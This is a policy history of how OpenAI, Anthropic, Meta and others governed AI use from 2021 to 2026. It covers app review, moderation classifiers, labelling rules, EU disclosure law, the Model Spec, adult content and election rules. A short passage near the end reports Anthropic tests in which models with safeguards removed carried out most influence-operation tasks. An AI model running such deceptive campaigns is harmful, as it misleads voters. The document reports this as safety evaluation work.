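OpenAI designed its early guidelines around the risks it foresaw, such as disinformation, but it later wrote that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common. A questionnaire completed before launch could show only what a developer intended, so OpenAI had to monitor the service to learn how people actually used it.

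## Approval gives way to monitoring, 2021 to 2023

At the start of November 2021, OpenAI still admitted developers from a waitlist and reviewed their apps before launch. A year later it had dropped both steps, but its written list of prohibitions had grown.

### The waitlist ends

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI let anyone in a supported country sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) credited the change to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter for developers. It still reviewed applications and limited access by country. AIwire noted that developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia could not use the API, and quoted the analyst James Kobielus, who wondered how OpenAI chose the countries and who made the decision.

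OpenAI made its content rules more explicit the same day it loosened this access rule. Developers could not knowingly generate, or knowingly let others generate, nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political persuasion, spam, deception and malware. The ban on adult material covered nearly all sexual content except sex education and wellness. OpenAI said its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses in this category from acceptable ones, and that it intended to allow some uses as the system improved. Kobielus thought the ban was too broad, and pointed out that censors had once banned *Ulysses* for passages that might fit the same description.

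That criticism was fair, but a company that checks fewer people in advance needs rules that software can apply. A filter can detect sexual text far more easily than literary merit.

### From review to registration to neither

OpenAI took apart the review of applications over the following year. OpenAI's changelog gives the dates.

| Date | Change | What a developer had to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
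| 18 November 2021 | Waitlist ended | Get the application approved |
| 19 January 2022 | Simpler guidelines for copywriting and articles | Get the application approved |
| 9 March 2022 | Guidelines reorganized as "App Review" | Get the application approved |
| 7 June 2022 | Guidelines reorganized by category of application, with requirements for each | Get the application approved |
| 25 October 2022 | No need to wait for a decision | Submit a form and comply with the policies |
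| 9 November 2022 | Registration ended | Comply with the policies |

The January change probably followed from what OpenAI had learned about misuse. The company had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the caps had little effect on policy violations in a pilot study, and that OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material were the greater risk.

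The forms also became shorter. OpenAI's original review form asked questions about risk and asked for a video of the application handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate request. A developer who later added a feature could expect to fill it in again. Once developers no longer had to wait for approval, OpenAI used a registration form that asked for a description of about two sentences, a short screen recording and a confirmation that the product complied.

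That later form had one technical condition. The application had to send end-user IDs, which are codes attached to each request that show which of the developer's customers made it. In the AI Dungeon dispute, OpenAI could only press the game's developer to act. With these IDs, OpenAI could point to a particular user, and the developer could block that person without filtering everyone else's stories.

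Developers on OpenAI's forum had mixed feelings about the October change. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system and called the new one "a sort of self-assessment". Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that it broke a rule.

Two weeks later OpenAI dropped registration as well. A user in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quoted the company's explanation that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". The user then asked whether OpenAI now allowed applications in which customers supply their own API keys, and nobody in the thread knew. Previously a reviewer could have answered this before launch, but developers now had to interpret the policy themselves and bear the risk of being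 wrong.

Some press coverage, including TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* of 1 March, dates the end of OpenAI's pre-launch review to March 2023. But OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the announcement behind that story, describes the removal as one of several changes made in response to six months of feedback, which fits the changelog's date of 9 November 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so if the changelog is right, OpenAI gave up prior approval before it knew how popular its own chatbot would be.

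*Structured access* (2022) noted that OpenAI had discouraged its customers from building open-ended chatbots. ChatGPT was itself an open-ended chatbot, and by March 2023 Snap was using OpenAI's API to run My AI, a general chatbot for paying Snapchat users.

### What OpenAI did instead of reviewing applications

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI monitored the use of its service. Automated classifiers, some based on machine learning and some on fixed rules, detected content that might violate the policies. If a user repeatedly asked for such content, OpenAI could warn them, suspend them temporarily or, in severe cases, ban them. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material. Staff also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to find kinds of abuse that no existing rule covered.

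One of these tools was OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, released free to developers on 10 August 2022. It assesses whether a piece of text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Inworld, a company that used it to keep virtual characters suitable for their audiences. The endpoint was free only for text generated with OpenAI's API, so a developer who moved to another model would lose free access.

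Such a classifier is hard to train because violations are rare in ordinary traffic, and a random sample of requests contains mostly harmless text. The same team's technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), describes active learning, in which the system finds more of the rare cases by selecting the examples that would be most useful for people to label. The paper also stresses the work that comes before training, such as defining each category and writing instructions for the labelers.

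OpenAI's moderation endpoint covered fewer than half of the nine categories the company had banned in November 2021. It did not test for spam, malware, deception or political persuasion, which are harder to recognize from a single piece of text. A marketing email, for example, becomes spam only when someone sends it to thousands of people who never asked for it. The move to monitoring therefore weakened OpenAI's rules about users' purposes more than its rules about content. The classifier had access only to the text, just as a router on NSFNET had access only to the traffic.

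### The merged policy of February 2023

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI combined its use case and content policies in a single document for all its models and services. The OpenAI text begins with a list of disallowed uses. Many were familiar, including malware, fraud, political campaigning and adult content. The new detail concerned professions and government:

- Nobody could use the models to practice law without authorization, or to offer tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing it.
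- Tailored financial advice required the same kind of review.
- Applications could not tell people that they had or did not have a particular health condition, or instruct them on how to cure or treat one.
- High-risk government decision-making was off limits.

Consumer products in medicine, finance, law and news also had to carry a disclaimer saying that they used AI and explaining its limitations.

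According to the changelog, OpenAI had already considered these industries high risk, so some of the prohibitions may have put in writing what reviewers used to decide privately. A legal startup no longer had to persuade a reviewer, but it had to pay a lawyer to check the answers. The medical rule was stricter because it made no exception for a doctor's review.

The chatbot rules, by contrast, had become much looser. Automated systems now had to tell people they were talking to an AI, and a product that simulated another person needed either that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Project December, which OpenAI had cut off in 2021, could have met that requirement by labeling its simulated characters. It would still have had to follow the content rules, but OpenAI now expected to enforce those itself.

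### BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and Llama 2

While OpenAI was loosening its approval process, other developers released models that people could use without approval. BigScience, an international research coalition organized by the AI company Hugging Face, published the weights of its language model BLOOM in July 2022. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Stability AI, a London startup, released the image generator Stable Diffusion the following month.

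Both models came with a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, which lets people use, modify and sell a model but lists things they may not do with it. BLOOM's license contained 13 restrictions, including bans on exploiting minors, giving medical advice, impersonating people, and predicting for the police whether someone would commit a crime. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Stable Diffusion's license repeated most of the list but left out the clause on impersonation, even though the model could produce pictures of real people.

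Neither license prohibited political campaigning or pornography involving adults, both of which OpenAI banned, and nobody monitored whether users complied. Stable Diffusion could run on a good gaming computer, but BLOOM was too large for most people to run, so it was a limited alternative for OpenAI's customers.

Meta moved further from prior approval in 2023. It had offered the first Llama in February only to researchers it approved case by case, and only for noncommercial work, but copies leaked within days. In July it released Llama 2 for commercial use as well. The license's acceptable use policy banned, among other things, military uses, illegal weapons and the unauthorized practice of professions such as law and medicine. To protect Meta's business, the license also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission and barred everyone from using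 Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model.

Meta's terms spread well beyond its own model. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, that used the Llama 2 license. Klyman also notes that the risks Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 matched the policy's prohibitions. That training gave the policy some effect on people who never read the license, at least until someone retrained the model.

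### Anthropic's and Google's early policies

Google published its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy in March 2023, and an early version of Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy took effect on 15 September. Neither required businesses to have each application approved. Anthropic said it might respond to violations with a warning, a change to the safety settings or a suspension, and gave an email address for businesses unsure whether their plans were allowed.

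The three companies banned most of the same plainly harmful content, such as child sexual abuse material, malware and incitement to violence. All three also banned pornography, though Google made an exception for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. They differed more over which uses to ban. OpenAI and Anthropic banned political campaigning and lobbying, while Google's much shorter policy had no separate rule on either. Anthropic's policy was the most detailed on surveillance and policing. It banned every law enforcement use except some by US agencies, such as office work and the search for missing persons.

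OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar worries about bad medical advice but assigned the responsibility for preventing it differently. OpenAI's February 2023 policy would have prohibited an app that told patients whether a rash they described was infected, because it did not allow apps to tell people whether they had a health condition. Anthropic would have allowed the app if a qualified professional checked each answer before the patient saw it and the developer disclosed that it used AI. Google mainly prohibited misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health, so the developer could not have passed the app off as a doctor.

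### Why OpenAI stopped approving applications

OpenAI explained the change by saying that its safeguards had improved, and good evidence supports this. Steven Adler, who joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast interview, that the company then had no content policy and that its filter was "really, really inaccurate". His team adjusted the filter, replaced it, and later built the Moderation endpoint. OpenAI also trained more of the desired behavior into the models, which left less for each developer to do. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, since the endpoint came out eleven weeks before developers could launch without waiting.

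Misuse also seemed uncommon. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021), OpenAI's Peter Welinder said the rate identified so far was "really, really low", but a poor filter would also find little misuse. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but in its March 2023 announcement it credited better monitoring without giving any figures.

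Better monitoring allowed OpenAI to drop approval, but it could have kept both. The growing number of applications is a more direct reason for the change. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 in March 2021, and by November AIwire put the figure in the thousands. Each application needed an individual judgment, and OpenAI's applied team, which turned its research into products, had about 30 people when Adler arrived. Ending the waitlist let many more developers start building.

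An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps". If so, they spent most of their time delaying products that they then allowed. Review may still have been useful, since developers who read the guidelines may have dropped or redesigned the riskiest products before applying. But published rules could have some of that effect without making developers wait. Prodigy had faced much the same problem with its message boards and had stopped reading every post in advance by 1994.

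The influence of competition is harder to assess. OpenAI had commercial reasons to make things easier for developers. TechCrunch reported that it faced growing pressure to turn a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and that it expected revenue of only $200 million in 2023. Adler said that when a rival allowed a use without some guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. Each company could argue that allowing a use added little risk because customers could already go to a competitor, and Adler warned that this reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

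The dates only partly support competition as the explanation. They fit well for images, since OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week to its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and ended the waitlist that September, about five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. But according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the service by then had more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million images a day, so OpenAI may have been ready to open it anyway. The dates fit less well for text, since OpenAI ended its waitlist eight months before BLOOM's release and stopped reviewing applications eight months before Llama 2's.

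Rival companies selling access to language models differed on whether customers needed approval before launching applications. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, in a copy from 2024, allows customers to launch without additional approval, while Cohere's undated *Usage Guidelines* requires every developer to have its use case approved. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*, which listed approval before production as one possible way to enforce usage rules, alongside filters, rate limits and monitoring. Anthropic did not make its API generally available until March 2024. A developer could evidently compete for business customers while still restricting access.

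Competition therefore explains OpenAI's wider range of permitted uses better than it explains the end of review. The growing number of applications gave the company a reason to stop checking each one, and by late 2022 its classifiers were good enough for it to take the risk. If the number of applications was the deciding factor, approval should survive where applicants are few and mistakes could do serious harm. OpenAI's 2026 requirements for national-security customers and model resellers fit that description.

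## Rules on publishing and labelling what a model produced, 2020 to 2026

In 2021, OpenAI required approval for any GPT-3 application that reached more than five people, but this rule did not apply to people who published text they had written with GPT-3, however many readers they had. In the forum thread *Who to contact for publishing?*, someone who had written part of a short film with GPT-3 asked how to get the script reviewed. Another user replied that, according to OpenAI's safety team, only apps that let other people generate text needed approval.

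### OpenAI's sharing and publication policy

Authors still had to follow rules. An undated early copy of OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* is probably from the spring or summer of 2022, because it mentions App Review and the content filter that came before the Moderation endpoint.

OpenAI allowed people to post GPT-3's text on social media and use the model in livestreams. Anyone who did so had to review each piece of text themselves, put their own or their company's name to it, label it as AI-generated "in a way no user could reasonably miss or misunderstand", and leave out anything that might offend. Streamers could review the text while streaming, so some might see an offensive answer at the same moment as their audience.

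The rules for books and stories were more detailed. Authors had to explain, in a foreword or somewhere similar, how much of the drafting and editing the model had done. OpenAI supplied a sample statement in which the author takes "ultimate responsibility" for the text. It also asked people not to present such work as wholly human-written or wholly machine-written. A Guardian headline from September 2020 would have broken this later rule, because it credited a robot with writing the entire article. In a note under the essay, editors explained that they had assembled it from eight GPT-3 drafts.

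Researchers had the most freedom. OpenAI welcomed papers about its API and did not require advance notice, though it asked researchers to report security problems immediately.

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, as of July 2026, is nearly the same as the earlier version. OpenAI has dropped the requirement to get approval before building a social media application, which was no longer needed after app review ended in 2022. It has also removed political campaigns from its examples of forbidden topics for co-written work, though its separate usage policy covers deceptive campaigning. The policy no longer includes an invitation to give OpenAI advance notice of research.

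Otherwise OpenAI seems to have neglected the document. The sample statement still names GPT-3, and the text still refers to an unfiltered "raw model", which is a poor description of ChatGPT. But the policy remains binding. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made it part of the contract with business customers, and the consumer terms that took effect in January 2026 require users to comply with it. OpenAI still listed it under *Terms & policies* in November 2026. Under a literal reading, someone who posts a birthday poem by ChatGPT on Facebook without a label breaks the rules. OpenAI could hardly check where all its users paste ChatGPT's answers, so this part of the policy relies on users' honesty.

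Since at least March 2023, OpenAI's terms of use have also contained a narrower rule, which forbids users to claim that a person wrote the model's output. A shop that posts an unlabelled product description arguably claims nothing about who wrote it, so it might comply with this rule while breaking the labelling rule in the sharing policy. The rule applies even though the terms give users ownership of the output.

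At least one other company, the cloud computing provider Voltage Park, has adopted OpenAI's social media rules almost word for word in its *AI Factory Sharing & Publication Policy*.

### AI21's limit of 100 people

AI21 Labs' early sharing rule banned automatic posting to public sites where more than 100 people might see the text. The company's guidelines also forbid leading the first reader of a text to believe that a human wrote it.

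Under AI21's rule, a hotel using the company's model to answer online reviews could not let software post the answers unchecked, because thousands of people could read the review site. If a receptionist approved each answer first, the hotel could post as many as it liked. The limit would not apply to a bot in the staff's private chat, because the chat is not a public site.

AI21's rule depended on how many people might see a post. Almost any public page could attract more than 100 readers, so in practice a person had to approve nearly everything published on the open web. The rule was still looser than OpenAI's February 2021 rule, which disallowed tweet generators even if a person checked every tweet. But a careless or malicious employee could approve hundreds of posts in an hour, so AI21's rule would slow a spammer but not stop one.

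Social platforms have their own rules on automated posting. The *Developer Agreement* of X (formerly Twitter) lets developers run automated accounts but requires them to label the accounts. Readers then know that an account is automated, but nobody has to check its posts before they appear.

### DALL·E 2 and realistic faces

OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 with tighter limits than GPT-3 had. Before the launch, 23 outside researchers looked for flaws in the system, and one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people had access, most of them OpenAI staff, academics and artists, and they could use it only for non-commercial purposes.

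OpenAI also asked these users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, linked this request to biases the model had picked up from its training data. Early users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed violations in about 30% of the flagged images, or fewer than about 450. But OpenAI had chosen these users carefully, so the low figure was a poor guide to how the public would use the model.

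OpenAI lifted the main limits within six months.

| Limit | In force from | Lifted |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing of photorealistic images with faces | Spring 2022 | 21 June 2022 |
| Non-commercial use only | April 2022 | 20 July 2022 |
| Automatic block on uploading realistic faces | June 2022 | September 2022 |

The June change loosened the sharing rule only for faces of people who do not exist. In an email to users quoted in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*, OpenAI attributed the change to two new limits on generation, meant to prevent deception. DALL·E 2 now rejected requests for any public figure, not just politicians as before, and blocked uploads of human faces. Jang had tied the original limit to bias instead.

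OpenAI most likely allowed commercial use of DALL·E images in July 2022 to earn revenue, not because its filters had improved. *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) gave users the right to sell their images, including those they had already made, and said that people were planning children's books, newsletters and game characters. The same day, OpenAI began charging $15 for 115 additional credits, each good for one request. Designers would have had little reason to pay for pictures they could not use in their work.

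By 20 September users could also upload and edit pictures of real people's faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI attributed this to new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse. Competition may have contributed, since Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion about four weeks earlier. That release came too late to have prompted the June and July changes, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some colleagues had wanted to get DALL·E 2 out because others were catching up.

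### Consent to a likeness

Once users could upload real faces, OpenAI's rules depended more on the consent of the person pictured. The company's 2023 policy had accepted a label such as "parody" in place of consent. By 3 October 2025, OpenAI prohibited the use of anyone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". Without a mayor's consent, this rule would allow an obvious caricature, which nobody would mistake for a photograph, but not a fake voicemail in the mayor's voice.

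OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, with its own social app. Users could create a "cameo", a reusable likeness of themselves that could appear in other people's videos. The *Sora 2 System Card* lists using another person's likeness without permission as a form of misuse. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photorealistic people and all video uploads. It had lifted its block on faces for still images three years earlier, but it imposed a similar restriction for video, which makes a more convincing fake.

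Consent is harder to apply to the dead. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request after users made disrespectful videos of him.

The current rules are stricter than the October 2025 test. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, forbid people who upload images or video from reproducing anyone's likeness without express consent and all necessary rights. The rule has no exception for images that nobody would take for real, so on its face it would cover the caricature of the mayor if the artist worked from an uploaded photograph.

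The same terms still place some limits on publication. Users may remix one another's cameos only within OpenAI's services. ChatGPT's spoken answers are for non-commercial use, and nobody may distribute them as standalone recordings. OpenAI does not explain the rule on recordings, which is much stricter than its rules for ChatGPT's written answers.

### From a promise to label to a mark in the file

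OpenAI's early sharing policy left all labelling to the user, but developers can also record a file's origin in the file itself. In February 2024 OpenAI began adding this data to images from DALL·E 3, a newer version of its image generator, using an industry standard called C2PA. Software that supports the standard can identify which tool made an image, even if the person who posted it did not say. But screenshots do not preserve the data, and many websites strip it from uploaded images.

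Contracts can discourage people from deliberately removing these marks. Businesses that create synthetic voices with OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. They may not intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of the speech's origin, and they must require the same of their own users.

OpenAI now also checks images before users can share them. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's description of the safeguards for its April 2026 image model, says the company screens the request and any uploaded pictures, then examines the finished image before showing it to the user. In spring 2022, OpenAI had relied partly on users not to share images of realistic faces.

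### The European Union's labelling duties

In the European Union, disclosure is now a legal duty as well as a contractual one. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, a law firm's guide, divides Article 50 of the EU's AI Act into four obligations:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read.
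- Organizations that use AI to recognize emotions or sort people by biometric features must inform the people concerned.
- Organizations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

All four obligations began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, delayed many other parts of the AI Act but gave only a short extension here. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The rule now covers both old and new systems. Companies do not have to label content they published before the duties began, according to the Luxembourg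 business federation FEDIL. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law requires developers to add a machine-readable mark, which can be invisible, but the duty to tell the audience covers only deepfakes and certain texts. Some news coverage made the law sound broader. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026), for example, told readers that any image or text created with AI must have a label saying so. Under the law, if an advertising agency in Paris generates a cartoon dragon, the developer must mark the file, but the agency does not need to label the advertisement. If the agency generates a realistic video of a real footballer praising a drink, it must tell viewers that the video is artificial. OpenAI's terms would still require the footballer's consent.

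The chatbot duty is the least novel of the four, because OpenAI already had a similar rule by February 2023. The AI Act extends this duty to developers that had no such rule, and a regulator can now enforce it.

For individuals, OpenAI's written policy is stricter than EU law. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems do not cover personal, non-professional activity, so a private birthday poem needs no label. OpenAI's sharing policy requires a novelist who wrote with its API to explain the use of AI to readers, but Article 50 of the Act usually does not. The Act puts more of the work on developers. This makes it easier to enforce, because a regulator can test whether a few large companies mark their files but cannot watch what millions of people post.

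### How internet providers treated published material

Internet providers restricted what customers published through the providers' equipment but rarely asked how customers had produced it. America Online checked members' web pages for obscenity, and cable companies banned home servers. Providers had no control over the same text if a customer printed it in a book. OpenAI's sharing policy still applies when a user publishes a text in a book or on another company's website, but OpenAI cannot remove the text from there and can usually do no more than close the user's account.

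Providers and authors also argued over who could use published work. In 1999 Yahoo bought GeoCities, which hosted millions of personal web pages, and claimed broad rights to reuse anything members had posted. Many members protested, and Yahoo backed down within days. OpenAI assigns its rights in most output to the user, but anyone who shares a video publicly on Sora lets the company reproduce and modify it to operate and promote its services.

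OpenAI has since become a web host itself. Its *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), updated on 6 November, cover websites and web applications that users create and publish with ChatGPT, and apply the usage policies to them. OpenAI can take down these pages as well as close the user's account, as GeoCities could.

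## Sexual content, politics, minors and professional advice, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's sharing policy applies once a model has written something. The Model Spec, a model behavior policy that OpenAI first published in May 2024, largely determines what the model will write. OpenAI widened permitted speech mainly by revising the Model Spec, so the changes do not appear in the changelog of its usage policy.

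### A wider range of permitted speech

On 12 February 2025 OpenAI published a major revision of the Model Spec. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), promised users "intellectual freedom" and said no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model did not cause significant harm. Under the revision, ChatGPT should still refuse to give detailed bomb-making instructions, but should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the new principle that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" and contrasts this approach with an earlier habit of avoiding controversial topics outright.

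Meta had loosened its hate speech rule five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not go as far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, barred the model from producing slurs or demeaning people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The model could make fun of a professor who asked for jokes about being short and bald, but it was not supposed to help a pupil taunt a gay classmate.

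That version gave each rule a level of authority, which determined who could change it:

- Root rules applied everywhere, and neither developers nor users could override them.
- System rules also came from OpenAI, which could vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer rules were defaults that a business building on the API could change.
- User rules were defaults that the person in the conversation could change by asking.
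- Guidelines were the weakest, and context alone could override them. Asking for a realistic pirate, for example, lifted the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI put as many rules as it could at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. Sexual content involving minors was the only material it prohibited in every context. The model could handle weapons recipes and private personal data only to translate, summarize or reformat text the user had supplied, since the user already had it. OpenAI allowed erotica and gore in scientific, historical, news and artistic contexts. In November 2021, it had banned nine broad categories of content, including political persuasion and nearly everything sexual.

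OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the spec, so people could still get refusals the company no longer wanted.

### From rules to values

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI called faithfulness to intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model GPT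 instead of "the assistant".

The new approach makes the most difference when an instruction is unclear or seems unwise. Suppose someone asks GPT to send an angry email. GPT may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had kept its red lines, which cover harms such as terrorism, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and essentially the same order of authority. Mowshowitz mainly criticized the new examples, many of which have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in a document meant to teach judgment. The reorganization changed OpenAI's explanation of its rules more than it changed what people could ask for.

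### OpenAI's plan for adult content

OpenAI had hoped to relax its ban on sexual material since 2021. After the first Model Spec came out, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and by October 2025 OpenAI was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate contexts. Until then, the model was supposed to leave out explicit detail. If a user asked for a steamy story about two people on a train, it could write about their attraction but not describe the sex. OpenAI had made this a system rule so that it could lift the restriction only for adults.

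That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT should "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for those who verified their age, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The news site Parameter reported that the feature would have covered only text, not explicit images, audio or video. OpenAI scheduled it for December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March the company confirmed it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported.

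The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to opposition from those three groups. Critics feared the chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. According to the technology site Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. OpenAI had raised the same worry about attachment in 2021, when it refused to approve open-ended chatbots.

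OpenAI also had a business reason, since it was dropping projects that its executives considered peripheral, and it shut down its Sora video app the same week. But if OpenAI had only been short of staff, it could have announced a later date, as it had done twice before. The indefinite delay suggests that the objections had some effect. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and the existing limits remained in place.

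Those limits are now mostly built into the model rather than written in the usage policy. OpenAI's 2023 policy banned adult content. The October 2025 and November 2026 versions ban sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, and sexual material that involves minors or reaches them, but they do not mention erotica about consenting adults. The model is still almost as restrained as before, so an adult who asks ChatGPT for an explicit story is likely to get a refusal, but does not clearly break a rule unless they try to get around the safeguards.

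### Anthropic's ban and the Grok images

Anthropic still bans sexually explicit material in its usage policy. The June 2024 and November 2026 versions contain the same four prohibitions, which cover depicting or requesting sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, incest and bestiality, and erotic chats. Neither version exempts fiction or education from these prohibitions. Read literally, the policy forbids a romance novelist to ask Claude for an explicit love scene, whereas the same request to ChatGPT would only result in a tamer scene.

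xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was far more permissive with its Grok chatbot and had offered a "spicy" mode for generating images. Around the beginning of 2026, people used Grok to "nudify" photographs of real people, including children, as Thurrott notes. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation into X.

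The scandal broke while OpenAI was preparing its adult mode and may have made investors more nervous about it. The connection is circumstantial, though, because Grok harmed real people who appeared in photographs, while OpenAI was planning erotic text, which does not humiliate anyone in the same way when the characters are invented.

OpenAI's policy already banned non-consensual intimate content in October 2025, so the scandal did not prompt that ban either. Anthropic's June 2024 policy covered such content only through its general ban on explicit material. Its current policy also specifically forbids creating intimate images of people without their consent, threatening to share them, or building tools to produce them.

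### Election rules at Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade using Claude to promote any candidate, party, issue or position, or to lobby officials about legislation. A resident who used Claude to write to the city council in favor of a bike lane law would have broken this rule.

In September 2025 Anthropic replaced this with a narrower rule, which prohibited uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or targeted particular voters. Anthropic explained that the broad ban had seemed appropriate while the effect of AI-generated content on elections was unknown, but that users had found it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how the company tested its models against these rules in April 2026 with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Anthropic now counted creating campaign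 content, which it had banned less than two years earlier, as legitimate.

The same tests give some support to the new emphasis on deception. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards, two of these models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that a real operation would still need substantial human direction.

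Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterm elections. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company had removed its ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign may now use Claude to write different messages for different voters, as long as it follows the rules on privacy and surveillance.

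Anthropic expanded its rules on deception. Users may not operate fake accounts, conceal who is paying for a political message, or send voters mass automated calls that hide their artificial origin. They also may not publish anything that falsely appears to come from a candidate or a news outlet. Because people increasingly use chatbots for information, another rule forbids setting up networks of supposedly independent websites that repeat the same claims so that search engines and AI systems will pick them up.

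Rijo also noticed that Anthropic now needs only to suspect a violation before acting, whereas it previously reserved the right to act when it learned of one. This makes rules against deception easier to enforce, since Anthropic can rarely prove from the text alone that a hundred letters from "concerned parents" came from one lobbying firm, but it also makes it easier to punish real parents by mistake. Anthropic also added a warning to its list of possible responses, which would be a sensible first step in such a case.

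### OpenAI's ban on campaigning

OpenAI's usage policy still prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning narrowly, as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will give, analyze polls or plan events, but not to produce mass emails, run a chatbot for voters or decide which voters should get which message. OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to particular groups even if a person checks each one before sending it.

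The following table shows how the two companies' policies would apply to a candidate for mayor.

| Request | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for the candidate to give | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an honest mass email asking for votes | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
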